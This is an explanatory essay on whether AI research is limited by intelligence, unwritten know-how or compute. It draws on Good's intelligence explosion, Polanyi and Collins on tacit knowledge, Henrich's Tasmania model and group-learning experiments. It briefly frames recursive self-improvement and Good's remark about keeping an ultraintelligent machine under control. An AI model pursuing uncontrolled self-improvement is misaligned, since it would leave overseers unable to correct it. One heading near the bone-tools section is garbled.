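# Is AI research progress limited by individual intelligence or by accumulated tacit knowledge?

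## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. How fast it could run depends on what limits AI research. The limit may be the intelligence of the people or machines doing the research. It may be know-how, the skills that research groups build up over years and mostly never write down. Or it may be the time and money it takes to run experiments on large computers.

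The case for a fast process goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. In the passage as Vernor Vinge quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

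The argument assumes that designing ability is what limits progress. Even if a machine designs better than any engineer, an explosion follows only if better designing is enough to produce better machines quickly. Cleverness doesn't shorten a three-month wait for a test result, and a designer who lacks some unwritten trick of the trade has to find it before going on. Good thought that cleverness alone would not produce the first ultraintelligent machine, because people also needed to understand more about the brain or about thought. This condition did not apply to the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use.

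Today's version of the argument relies more on the number of researchers than on their genius. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the AI policy research organization GovAI points out that only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI. Developers could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI system in parallel. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns to research labor. This argument still assumes a version of Good's premise, namely that a shortage of research labor was limiting progress.

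The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in it is. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularized the term, used it to mean a program that rewrites the algorithm it is running. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), now applies it to AI research so fully automated that no human needs to intervene. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor. The shift matters to the question because a program editing its own code might need little besides its own reasoning, whereas building a successor means assembling data, occupying thousands of chips for weeks and testing the result.

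Such a process needs an automated researcher, an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets research with little or no human help. OpenAI is aiming for one by March 2028. It says it has already met its earlier goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. People still choose the intern's research, but Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

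### The research cycle

AI researchers choose a question, write code to test an idea, run small experiments, scale up whatever looks promising, interpret the results, keep what works, and then start again. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, make sense of unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch running experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets.

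In an invented example, a team at an AI company suspects that training its language model on near-copies of the same web pages is wasteful. The team wants to know whether a stricter filter on the training data would let a model reach the same test score with less compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. An engineer writes the filter in two days. The team then trains twelve small models, three for each of four filter settings, because scores vary a little by chance. A training run is one complete execution of the process that produces a model from data and compute, and each small model takes one ten-thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run. The best setting saves 20% of the compute. At ten times the size, the saving drops to 12%. At a hundred times the size, the run should take a week, but the model's error rises sharply on the fourth day and never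 comes back down.

Somebody now has to work out why. The filter may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the idea may be fine and some other setting wrong. A colleague who has seen such a spike before guesses that the filter removed mostly short pages, leaving fewer and more similar documents in each training step, and that each step therefore changes the model too much. The team lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of those changes, and repeats the run, which takes another week. This time it finishes, with a saving of 10%, and the company uses the filter in its next full training run.

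Gains of 10% become large when they multiply together. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls such gains compute multipliers in a company video that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute train a model that used to need 100. A 10% saving is a multiplier of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and thirteen independent savings of that size give nearly a fourfold multiplier (1/0.9¹³ ≈ 3.9). Algorithmic progress is the general name for improvements in methods that give the same AI performance for less compute. Anthropic thinks most progress in the field is incremental. People scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart.

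### Codified and tacit knowledge

The filter's code and its best setting are codified knowledge, which is recorded in papers, code, data or manuals that others can use without meeting the author. The colleague's hunch about the spike drew on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a skilled person uses but has not written down or cannot write down.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi argued that the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the small muscular movements that make it up without focusing on them. Someone who concentrates on the movements loses the knack. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell",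 opens Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension*, where the example is recognizing a familiar face among a million others.

People do teach cycling and medicine, but Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap for the pupil to bridge. For example, a textbook's list of the symptoms of a disease is useless to a student who has not learned at the bedside how to apply it. A student who learns to apply the list has discovered something the teacher was unable to put into words.

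These examples run together several different reasons for not telling. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separated them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010):

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but do not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives two ordinary causes: someone is keeping a secret, or someone does not realize what the other person needs to know.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle.
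- Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to cycle through traffic.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell out the collective kind. In practice the three are usually mixed, and they feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who knows. AI research has plenty of candidates for relational knowledge, such as a company's secret recipe for its training data, or a setting that an author leaves out because every colleague already uses it. A field's shared sense of when a gain is big enough to believe looks more collective. Bodily skill can hardly matter much in work that consists of writing code and reading graphs.

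Whether knowledge is tacit may also depend on who is trying to use it. Polanyi gave a formula for staying on a bicycle: at speed *v* and angle of imbalance *α*, steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*. No person can ride that way, but Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, and that this part of cycling is therefore "not quite so tacit after all". The philosopher Tim Thornton objects, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that Collins has described the task rather than the human rider's knowledge, which a robot's success cannot change. Thornton seems right about the rider, but the task matters for the question of what limits research. If a machine can do the job by a written method that no human could follow, the human's inability to explain it no longer limits research.

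The study of human evolution has a parallel to collective knowledge in cumulative culture, a body of skills built up over generations that no single member could have invented alone. It depends on social learning, which means acquiring a skill or belief from others. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna use the name collective brain for a population whose linked members together produce and keep innovations. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) they argue that human brilliance comes from this sharing and not from raw individual brainpower. A larger population has more chances to hit on a new idea and is less likely to lose a rare skill. They point out that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. They call the contrary belief, that inventions come from the processing power of single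 great minds, "the myth of the heroic brain". Good's ultraintelligent machine would be an extreme example of a heroic brain, although Henrich and Muthukrishna are writing about people. A large number of AI systems in contact with one another might also be a collective brain.

### Three candidate limits

Suppose first that reasoning ability is the limit. AI research then moves as fast as people can think of good ideas and draw the right conclusions from results. A stronger reasoner with the same documents and computers should make much faster progress. A capable newcomer, given only the published paper on the duplicate filter, should rebuild it within days, work out why a large run might fail, and start improving the filter. Losing veterans should do little harm if equally able people replace them. Extra chips should also help little, because the group would not know what to do with them.

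If know-how is the limit, the same newcomer gets stuck. The paper describes the filter and the 10% saving but leaves out the lower learning rate, which the team thought too trivial to mention. The newcomer's large run fails on the fourth day, just as the team's did. A clever newcomer can rule out some causes, but a ten-minute call to the original team would identify the right one. People should therefore fail with the paper alone and succeed after contact with someone who has done the work. Groups should lose abilities when experienced members leave, even if every document and machine stays in place, and rival companies should catch up more when staff change jobs than when papers come out. Collins's distinctions make the prediction more specific. Fuller documentation, or an AI system that reads the company's whole archive of code and messages, would close a relational gap. A collective gap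 would persist until the newcomer had spent a long time working inside the group.

If experiments and their compute are the limit, even a newcomer who has the paper, the archive and the team on the telephone must wait a week for the run, and cannot start it without the chips. More researchers, or cleverer ones, mainly produce a longer queue of untested ideas, while doubling the compute speeds up the same staff. Toner and colleagues describe one version of this view with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to take up most of the total time. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if a research cycle takes four weeks, half of it human work and half waiting for runs, an automated researcher that does the human half a hundred times faster shortens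 the cycle to just over two weeks. That is a speed-up of 1.98, and an infinitely fast researcher would raise it only to 2.

That calculation assumes that the automated researcher runs the same experiments as the people it replaces. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, or find small ones that reliably predict the results of large ones, so reasoning can replace some compute. How much it can replace is probably the most important unknown in the dispute.

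Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments people can run and how quickly. It therefore expects compounding acceleration even if its models never acquire research taste, the skill of judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. But the same claim can also be used to argue that acceleration will be limited. If progress depends on the pace of experiments, and the supply of chips sets that pace, then faster coding soon stops helping. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and the growth of the power grid as possible constraints in place of intelligence, but calls a stall unlikely.

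Research taste is hard to classify as either intelligence or tacit knowledge. It may be a form of reasoning, in which case a sufficiently strong model has it from the start. Or it may be know-how built up over years of watching experiments fail, and a model would then need some record of those failures, many of which researchers never publish.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe could explain away almost any result. Those who expected slow progress attributed rapid automation to tasks that were unusually easy to specify and check. Those who expected fast progress attributed failures to clumsy software tools that someone would soon fix. Results are harder to dismiss when a comparison changes only ability, tacit knowledge or compute and holds the other two constant, such as testing a stronger model with the same files and chips, the same model with and without a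 laboratory's internal notes, or the same team with twice the compute. A failed attempt to reproduce a paper does little by itself to identify the limiting factor, since the newcomer may have lacked any of the three.

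## Models and field evidence of skill loss in small populations

People on a remote island have the same inborn abilities as people on the nearest mainland, but far fewer others to learn from. If islanders lost skills that mainlanders kept, lower intelligence would be an unlikely reason, and the loss would be good evidence that technology depends on shared know-how. Researchers disagree sharply about how often such losses happened, because people also stop making tools they no longer need.

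### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how a population could lose a useful skill even though everyone in it tries to learn from the best. In the model, *N* people practise a craft, such as making nets, and each has a score for how well they do it. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net maker. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through a lucky error or an experiment that works.

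Henrich describes the learners' scores with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Alpha (α) sets the curve's position. It is the distance between the expert's score and the learners' most common score, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. Beta (β) sets the curve's width, so it is large when people watching the same expert form different ideas of what to do.

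Average skill rises because learners copy the best person and not a typical one. In a Gumbel population the best of *N* people stands, on average, β ln *N* above the mean. Average skill also falls, because copies are imperfect. The long upper tail puts the mean of a Gumbel curve 0.577β above its most common value, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. This is the transmission loss, the average amount of skill that a learner fails to pick up from a model. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives Henrich's equation:

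change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the smallest population that avoids decline:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

| α/β | Smallest population that avoids decline | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
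| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 therefore goes from improving slowly to declining slowly, while skills with ratios of 5 and 7 keep improving. The model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest crafts but keep the easy ones.

The logarithm comes from the upper tail of the curve, where high scores become exponentially rarer. A population needs about 2.7 times as many people for its expected best learner to score one β higher. Growing from 100 learners to 1,000 therefore adds as much to the pace of improvement as growing from one million to ten million. Improving copying is often easier than adding learners. Cutting α by one β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7, so a good manual could help as much as thousands of extra learners. Extra learners also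 help only if they differ from one another, which makes the equation hard to apply to identical copies of an AI system.

*N* is the number of people who can learn from each other, which may differ greatly from the census count. Trade and marriage between villages raise it. Concentrating all teaching in a few people can lower it. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, which adapts a related measure from genetics, finds that one-to-many teaching can make a population behave like a much smaller one.

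The thresholds in the table also depend heavily on the Gumbel curve. Henrich tried a logistic curve and got nearly the same numbers, but the logistic has the same kind of upper tail, so this was an easy test. A normal curve has a much thinner upper tail. If the average learner falls 3.85 standard deviations short of the expert, about 140 people can maintain the skill when scores follow a Gumbel curve, but it takes about 10,000 when they follow a normal curve. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues call the difference slight in their reply to critics, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, and point out that larger populations still do better under a normal curve. They are right about the direction of the effect, but the thresholds are not usable as estimates for real societies. Other assumptions change even the shape of the relationship between population and skills. In the model of *Greater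 than the sum of its parts?*, separate groups combine their inventions into new ones, and small changes in population then have disproportionately large effects on the number of skills.

There is at least one measurement from the field. Henrich and colleagues report a study by the anthropologist Adrian Bell of Tongan women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skill followed a Gumbel curve, and Bell's estimates of α and β implied that the technique could easily die out if the instructors were not good enough. The technique, which had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, had already died out once after European contact, and its reconstruction began with a tattered museum specimen.

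### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off from the mainland by 200 kilometres of water. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians whom Europeans met had only about 24 kinds of tool. They hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs, and kept warm with wallaby skins and grease. On the Australian side of the strait, people had spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and snug possum-skin cloaks.

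Some of the difference seems to have arisen after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island by about 3,800 years ago, although fish had earlier supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat. Stone tools meanwhile improved a little, which the model permits for easier skills. Henrich estimates that about 1,000 adults could learn any one craft from each other, based on an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. In the model, that many people can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.5.

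Henrich argues that climate can't explain the pattern, because the people of Tierra del Fuego ate similar foods in an even colder place and had far more equipment than the Tasmanians. They fished with nets, barbed spears and baited lines, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

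Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, dispute nearly all of this. Henrich had written that mainlanders owned hundreds more tools. Collard and colleagues traced the figure to the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had guessed at a combined total for several mainland peoples. Systematic counts of food-getting tools exist for only five Aboriginal peoples, and they range from 11 to 16. The Tasmanians had 11, as did the Tiwi, who live on two islands off the north coast.

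Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. They say the same about the number of parts in the tools, but here they seem to understate the gap. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in all and the Tiwi's 14, against 32, 42 and 63 for the other three peoples. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi were both islanders with little or no outside contact, which fits Henrich's model, although five cases are too few to settle much.

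The bone tools are a more serious problem for Henrich. In *Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity**

The main objection to blaming Tasmania's small population is that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, shell necklaces and bark canoes, all of which were harder. A population too small to keep making bone points should have lost canoes first. Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. Henrich and colleagues reply only briefly to the objection, saying that the bone tools must be considered as part of a whole package. Sewing warm clothes with a bone point may be hard even if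 the point itself is simple.

The loss of fishing is even less certain. The fish bones at Rocky Cape may come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there, and some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish. Even if Tasmanians did give up fish, that would not prove they had lost the ability to catch them. Claes Andersson, who studies complex systems, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argue that people with plenty of seals and shellfish had little reason to fish. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood, even on the coast, while their population was growing.

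Collard and colleagues suggest that conditions changed and people no longer needed to do the jobs they had used bone points for, perhaps making clothes. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. Ron Vanderwal, an archaeologist who also thought that the Tasmanians were adapting, put the loss of warm clothing in a period when the climate was cooling and such clothing would have been more useful.

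The Tasmanian evidence therefore shows that people abandoned at least one craft, but not that they lost the ability to practise it. They kept making canoes and baskets, which fits adaptation better than a general loss of skill, though nobody has shown what replaced the bone points. This evidence is too weak to support the model Henrich built on it.

### Canoes and kayaks

Other losses are harder to explain as choices. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people in the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, relied on bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group, though their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. On the neighbouring Banks Islands, people had gone without canoes for a time and then gradually begun to relearn how to build them, but the new canoes were cruder than the old ones. Neither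 place lacked wood, and it is hard to see why islanders would not want good canoes. Still, Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence isn't detailed enough to favour any particular model.

The sequence of events is clearer for the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, a group of perhaps 200 people. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the pronged fish spears called leisters. They went without these tools for about forty years, while their numbers fell. In the 1860s a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit learned the lost crafts from them. Their new kayaks looked like those of Baffin Island.

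Here the experts died before they had taught enough people, which could happen to even a very easy craft in a small enough group. Henrich's equation instead describes skill eroding over many generations of imperfect copying. The case still bears directly on the value of know-how, because the survivors had every reason to want kayaks, and some must have seen them in use, yet they recovered the craft only when teachers came. Much of the story rests on testimony collected later, so it is uncertain how much the survivors remembered.

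### Counting tools across societies

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the marine fishing and hunting tools of ten farming and fishing peoples in Oceania, which avoids relying on the history of a single island. Larger populations tended to have more tools and more parts per tool, even after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each place. The smallest population, on Malekula, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while the largest, in Hawaii, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, so the returns to population diminish steeply, as they do in Henrich's model. The relationship has exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia, with 1,500 people.

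The main alternative to population size as an explanation for complex tools is the risk of food shortages. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, people have more reason to make specialized tools, which tend to have more parts. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) tested both explanations on 40 farming and herding groups and also found that population size predicted the number and complexity of tools.

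Hunter-gatherers give the opposite result. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Only the two on food producers favoured population size. The other six dealt with hunter-gatherers:

- Three regression studies covered 20 groups worldwide, 49 groups worldwide and 85 groups in western North America. In each, measures of environmental risk predicted how elaborate a group's technology was, and population size did not once risk was in the analysis.
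- Read reanalysed the 20 groups with an extra measure of risk, the length of the growing season. Risk mattered most, how often groups moved mattered somewhat, and population size did not matter.
- In Texas, the variety of stone points between 13,000 and 400 years ago followed global temperature and not population.
- On the Californian coast, people switched from nets to hooks and lines as population density fell. They switched quickly and used new kinds of hook, whereas people who were losing a skill should have slid slowly back to an old method.

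Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, reject what critics call the treadmill model. Critics use that name because, in the model, a population must keep producing exceptional learners just to maintain its current level of skill.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the hunter-gatherer studies used the wrong measure of population size. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, but most of the studies used the sizes of local communities that were in constant contact with each other. The data for western North America treat nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for yearly rituals. The data also separate the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California, who shared a shell currency. Comparing such groups is rather like testing the theory by counting the kinds of tools in different American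 cities.

The population counts are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues checked the counts for 15 Californian groups against an older review of census evidence, and only one matched. The studies' source gives 360 people for the Northern Foothills Yokuts, while the review gives 3,900. Errors that large could hide a real effect. Henrich and colleagues add that several of the six studies reuse much of the same data, and that the critics left out supporting evidence from elsewhere. In Polynesia, for example, larger populations gain new words faster and lose old ones more slowly.

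Collard and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that researchers obtained most of the hunter-gatherer figures the same way as those for farmers, so bad counts should have spoiled both sets of results. Henrich and colleagues deny that the methods were the same. The study of 40 groups used different sources and much larger units, including Korea and Rwanda.

The objection about contact seems right, but if neighbouring groups formed one large pool of learners, the hunter-gatherer studies are evidence neither for nor against the theory. Isolated islands are the fairest test, and the results there support the theory, though the sample was only ten. Specialization could also explain those results, because larger societies have more specialists, who practise one craft for longer and so can do more difficult work. Neither of the two favourable studies controlled for this. *Cultural specialization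 as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing a population into guilds can increase both the number of skills and the risk of losing them.

### Who learns from whom

The critics also dispute the model's assumption that everyone copies the best person. Vaesen and colleagues report simulations in which population size has no effect on skill if children copy only a parent or if people copy whatever is most common. If people copy at random, size matters only within a certain range. They say field studies of small societies show that people learn mostly from their parents.

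Henrich had already dealt with part of this objection. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and a parent otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Change becomes slower, but the smallest sustainable population stays the same unless *p* is zero. So the dispute is about whether people ever look beyond their parents for someone better, and there is good evidence that they do. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they learned most skills from their parents, but in the same study boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. In Fiji, people learn first from their families and later from others, especially for skills in which some people are much better than the rest. Several laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes also support this.

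The critics' case is stronger on what happens after skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of a community that used to net 100 fish a day, loses some members, and now catches only 90. For Henrich's explanation of lost tools to hold, the community must give up nets for something simpler. It might instead practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch, since it has fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools fail completely rather than gradually. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, rather than bows that are 10% worse. Each description fits some technologies, but Henrich's equation represents skill as a single smoothly varying number and doesn't distinguish between them.

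A related model, the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, proposes that people came to copy each other so much because large brains evolved mainly to acquire and store knowledge, much of it learned from others. In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, which Henrich and colleagues describe, genes and culture evolve together from a small population that does little social learning. Individuals come to rely heavily on learning from others and get better at choosing whom to copy, and larger, better-connected populations end up with more skills. This makes Henrich's assumption about learners more plausible, but it is not evidence about any particular population.

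### Stranded explorers

European explorers provide another kind of evidence, because they were capable adults who arrived in unfamiliar places without local teachers. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the same area for generations by hunting seals through the ice, sewing clothes from caribou skin and building snow houses.

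In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They began eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha prepared in several steps and ground into flour. The explorers seem to have skipped some of these steps, probably leaving in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they wasted away even though they ate plenty. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich retells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

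Franklin's case is the weaker of the two because more than a hundred men, many of them ill, left the ships together in a region where the Netsilik lived in small, scattered groups. Skilled hunters might also have failed to feed so many. Burke and Wills had access to a food that their neighbours lived on, but their intelligence was not enough for them to work out how to prepare it. *The cultural evolution of technology* states the general claim: "People don't invent complex tools, populations do."

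The nardoo story also shows how know-how can replace experiments. The harm took weeks to appear, and a starving person has no time for a second trial. With a year's supplies and a few volunteers, the explorers might well have worked out the method. The Yandruwandha could have given them the results of trials that other people had already run.

### People who learn with AI

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use Henrich's equation to ask what AI might do to human skill. They compare people who use AI as a complement, asking for advice but doing the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. Both uses lower α by bringing learners closer to the expert and lower β by making learners' results more alike, but substitution lowers both by more.

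In their main example, complementary use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half. Henrich's equation gives the consequences for a craft with α = 7 and β = 1, practised by 1,000 people. The average learner falls 6.4 points short of the expert without AI, 5.1 with AI as a complement and 3.2 with AI as a substitute, so any individual does best by substituting. But if everyone makes the same choice, average skill grows by about 0.5 points per generation without AI, 1.5 with complementary use and 0.24 with substitution. Because substitution halves both α and β, it leaves the smallest sustainable population unchanged at 616 but halves the pace of improvement.

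Zhong and colleagues' simulations show the same conflict. Populations that adopt substitution are ahead at first, but those that adopt complementary use overtake them after 18 generations of learning. When people are free to imitate anyone who is doing well, substitution still spreads through the whole population because its benefits come sooner. Complementary use prevails only if people belong to groups and mostly copy others within their own group, which gives a group time to benefit from its greater variety. In one set of simulations, more than 90% of copying had to happen within groups.

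In the main example, human skill keeps improving under substitution, but more slowly. With other percentages, it would decline. If AI cut α by 20% but β by half, the smallest sustainable population for the same craft would rise from 616 to about 41,000, and a community of 1,000 would lose almost two points per generation. Which case is more realistic depends on how much AI narrows the range of what people try, compared with how much it helps them learn. Zhong and colleagues have no measurements of either effect over several generations. They also say that faster learning with AI might bring people to a high level before any slowdown, and that better AI systems might by then supply the missing variety.

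The model leaves out the loss of a person's ability to work without AI, because it counts whatever they produce with AI's help as their own skill. Someone who hands over nearly all the work can score well without being able to do any of it alone.

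## Experiments on how groups accumulate solutions

Records of island toolkits leave it unclear whether people lost a skill because too few of them remained to learn it or because they no longer needed it. Laboratory experiments remove much of this ambiguity because all participants have the same goal, usually a higher score and the money that comes with it, and researchers control how many people each participant can learn from. But the experiments involve only minor skills, and a generation lasts a few minutes.

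In a transmission chain, each set of participants, called a generation, works on the same problem and hands its solutions to the next. Nobody stays for the whole chain, so if later generations do better, they must have gained something from the people before them. The psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen pioneered the method with groups of four who built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay as newcomers gradually replaced the original members. Later towers were taller, as Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) recount in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

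The experiments bear on two rival explanations of complex culture that Stout and Hecht (2017) set side by side, individual intelligence and faithful copying.

### Group size

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on group size. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes how 366 male students, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, watched videos on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew these tools in a computer game. Nets were harder to draw but earned more. After each round, players could see how the others had done and watch the steps behind one of their designs. Unlike in a transmission chain, the same people stayed for all 15 rounds.

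Tools were more likely to improve and less likely to get worse in larger groups. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making nets. In the last round, eight of the pairs drew only arrowheads, compared with five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen. There were 12 to 15 groups of each size.

In *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A group of sixteen has sixteen chances to contain a net maker, so it should keep nets more often even if its members are no better at learning. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex's team estimated that a single player had an 80% chance of ending up with only arrowheads. At that rate, both members of a pair would end up with only arrowheads 64% of the time (0.8²), but all the members of a group of sixteen would less than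 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). The observed counts fit these figures. The share of individuals who made nets also rose with group size, but by so little that chance could explain it.

Bigger groups therefore kept the harder skill mostly because they had more members who might retain it. Derex's team points out that theory predicts exactly this effect of group size. The result supports the claim that large populations lose fewer skills, but it is only weak evidence that anyone learns better in a large group.

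The evidence that people learn better when they have more people to learn from comes from *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), in which Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared chains with one person per generation to chains with five. Newcomers to the five-person chains could learn from any of the five people before them, while those in the one-person chains could learn from only one. In one experiment, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, skill rose steadily in the five-person chains but did not improve in the one-person chains. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster in the one-person chains. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone in the five-person chains was outperforming those in the one-person chains. A larger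 group's better chance of including an expert cannot explain why every member did better.

Caldwell and Millen found no such benefit in 2010, when they asked people to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible. It made no difference whether participants studied one, two or three earlier planes. But all participants had the same total time, so those with three planes had less time for each.

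*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) fixed this problem and found that larger groups did worse. The 543 students had 90 seconds to study each earlier paper plane and five minutes to fold their own. Some worked in chains, where each generation had one, two or four people who studied every plane from the generation before. Others worked alone and folded eight planes in a row, studying only their own last attempt.

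| What each participant studied | Number of chains | Planes folded per chain | Change in flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own last plane | 31 | 8 | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | 16 | 8 | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | 8 | 16 | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | 8 | 32 | −0.23 m |

The two small changes in the table could be due to chance. The larger groups started with an advantage, because the best of four first attempts flew further than a typical single attempt. In every condition, participants copied the better planes more closely than the worse ones. But copies became less faithful overall as the number of planes rose, and Fay and colleagues suspect that the distances and folds of four planes were more than people could remember.

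Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that learners in Henrich's model choose whom to copy, whereas these students had to spend equal time on good and bad planes. They count five experiments, by four research groups, in which larger groups did better. They admit that most of these experiments also depart from the model, because participants could combine ideas from several people, while Henrich's learners each copy one person.

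The objection explains the conflict fairly well. Muthukrishna's participants knew everyone's scores and mostly copied the best person, so having more people to learn from added little difficulty, whereas Fay's participants had to sort through everything. In terms of Henrich's equation, a larger group had more learners but also a larger transmission loss. A researcher facing thousands of new papers with no reliable ranking may be closer to Fay's participants.

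Students who folded eight planes alone improved as much as chains of eight people who folded one each. On a problem this small, passing work between people had no advantage over letting one person continue.

### Connection and diversity

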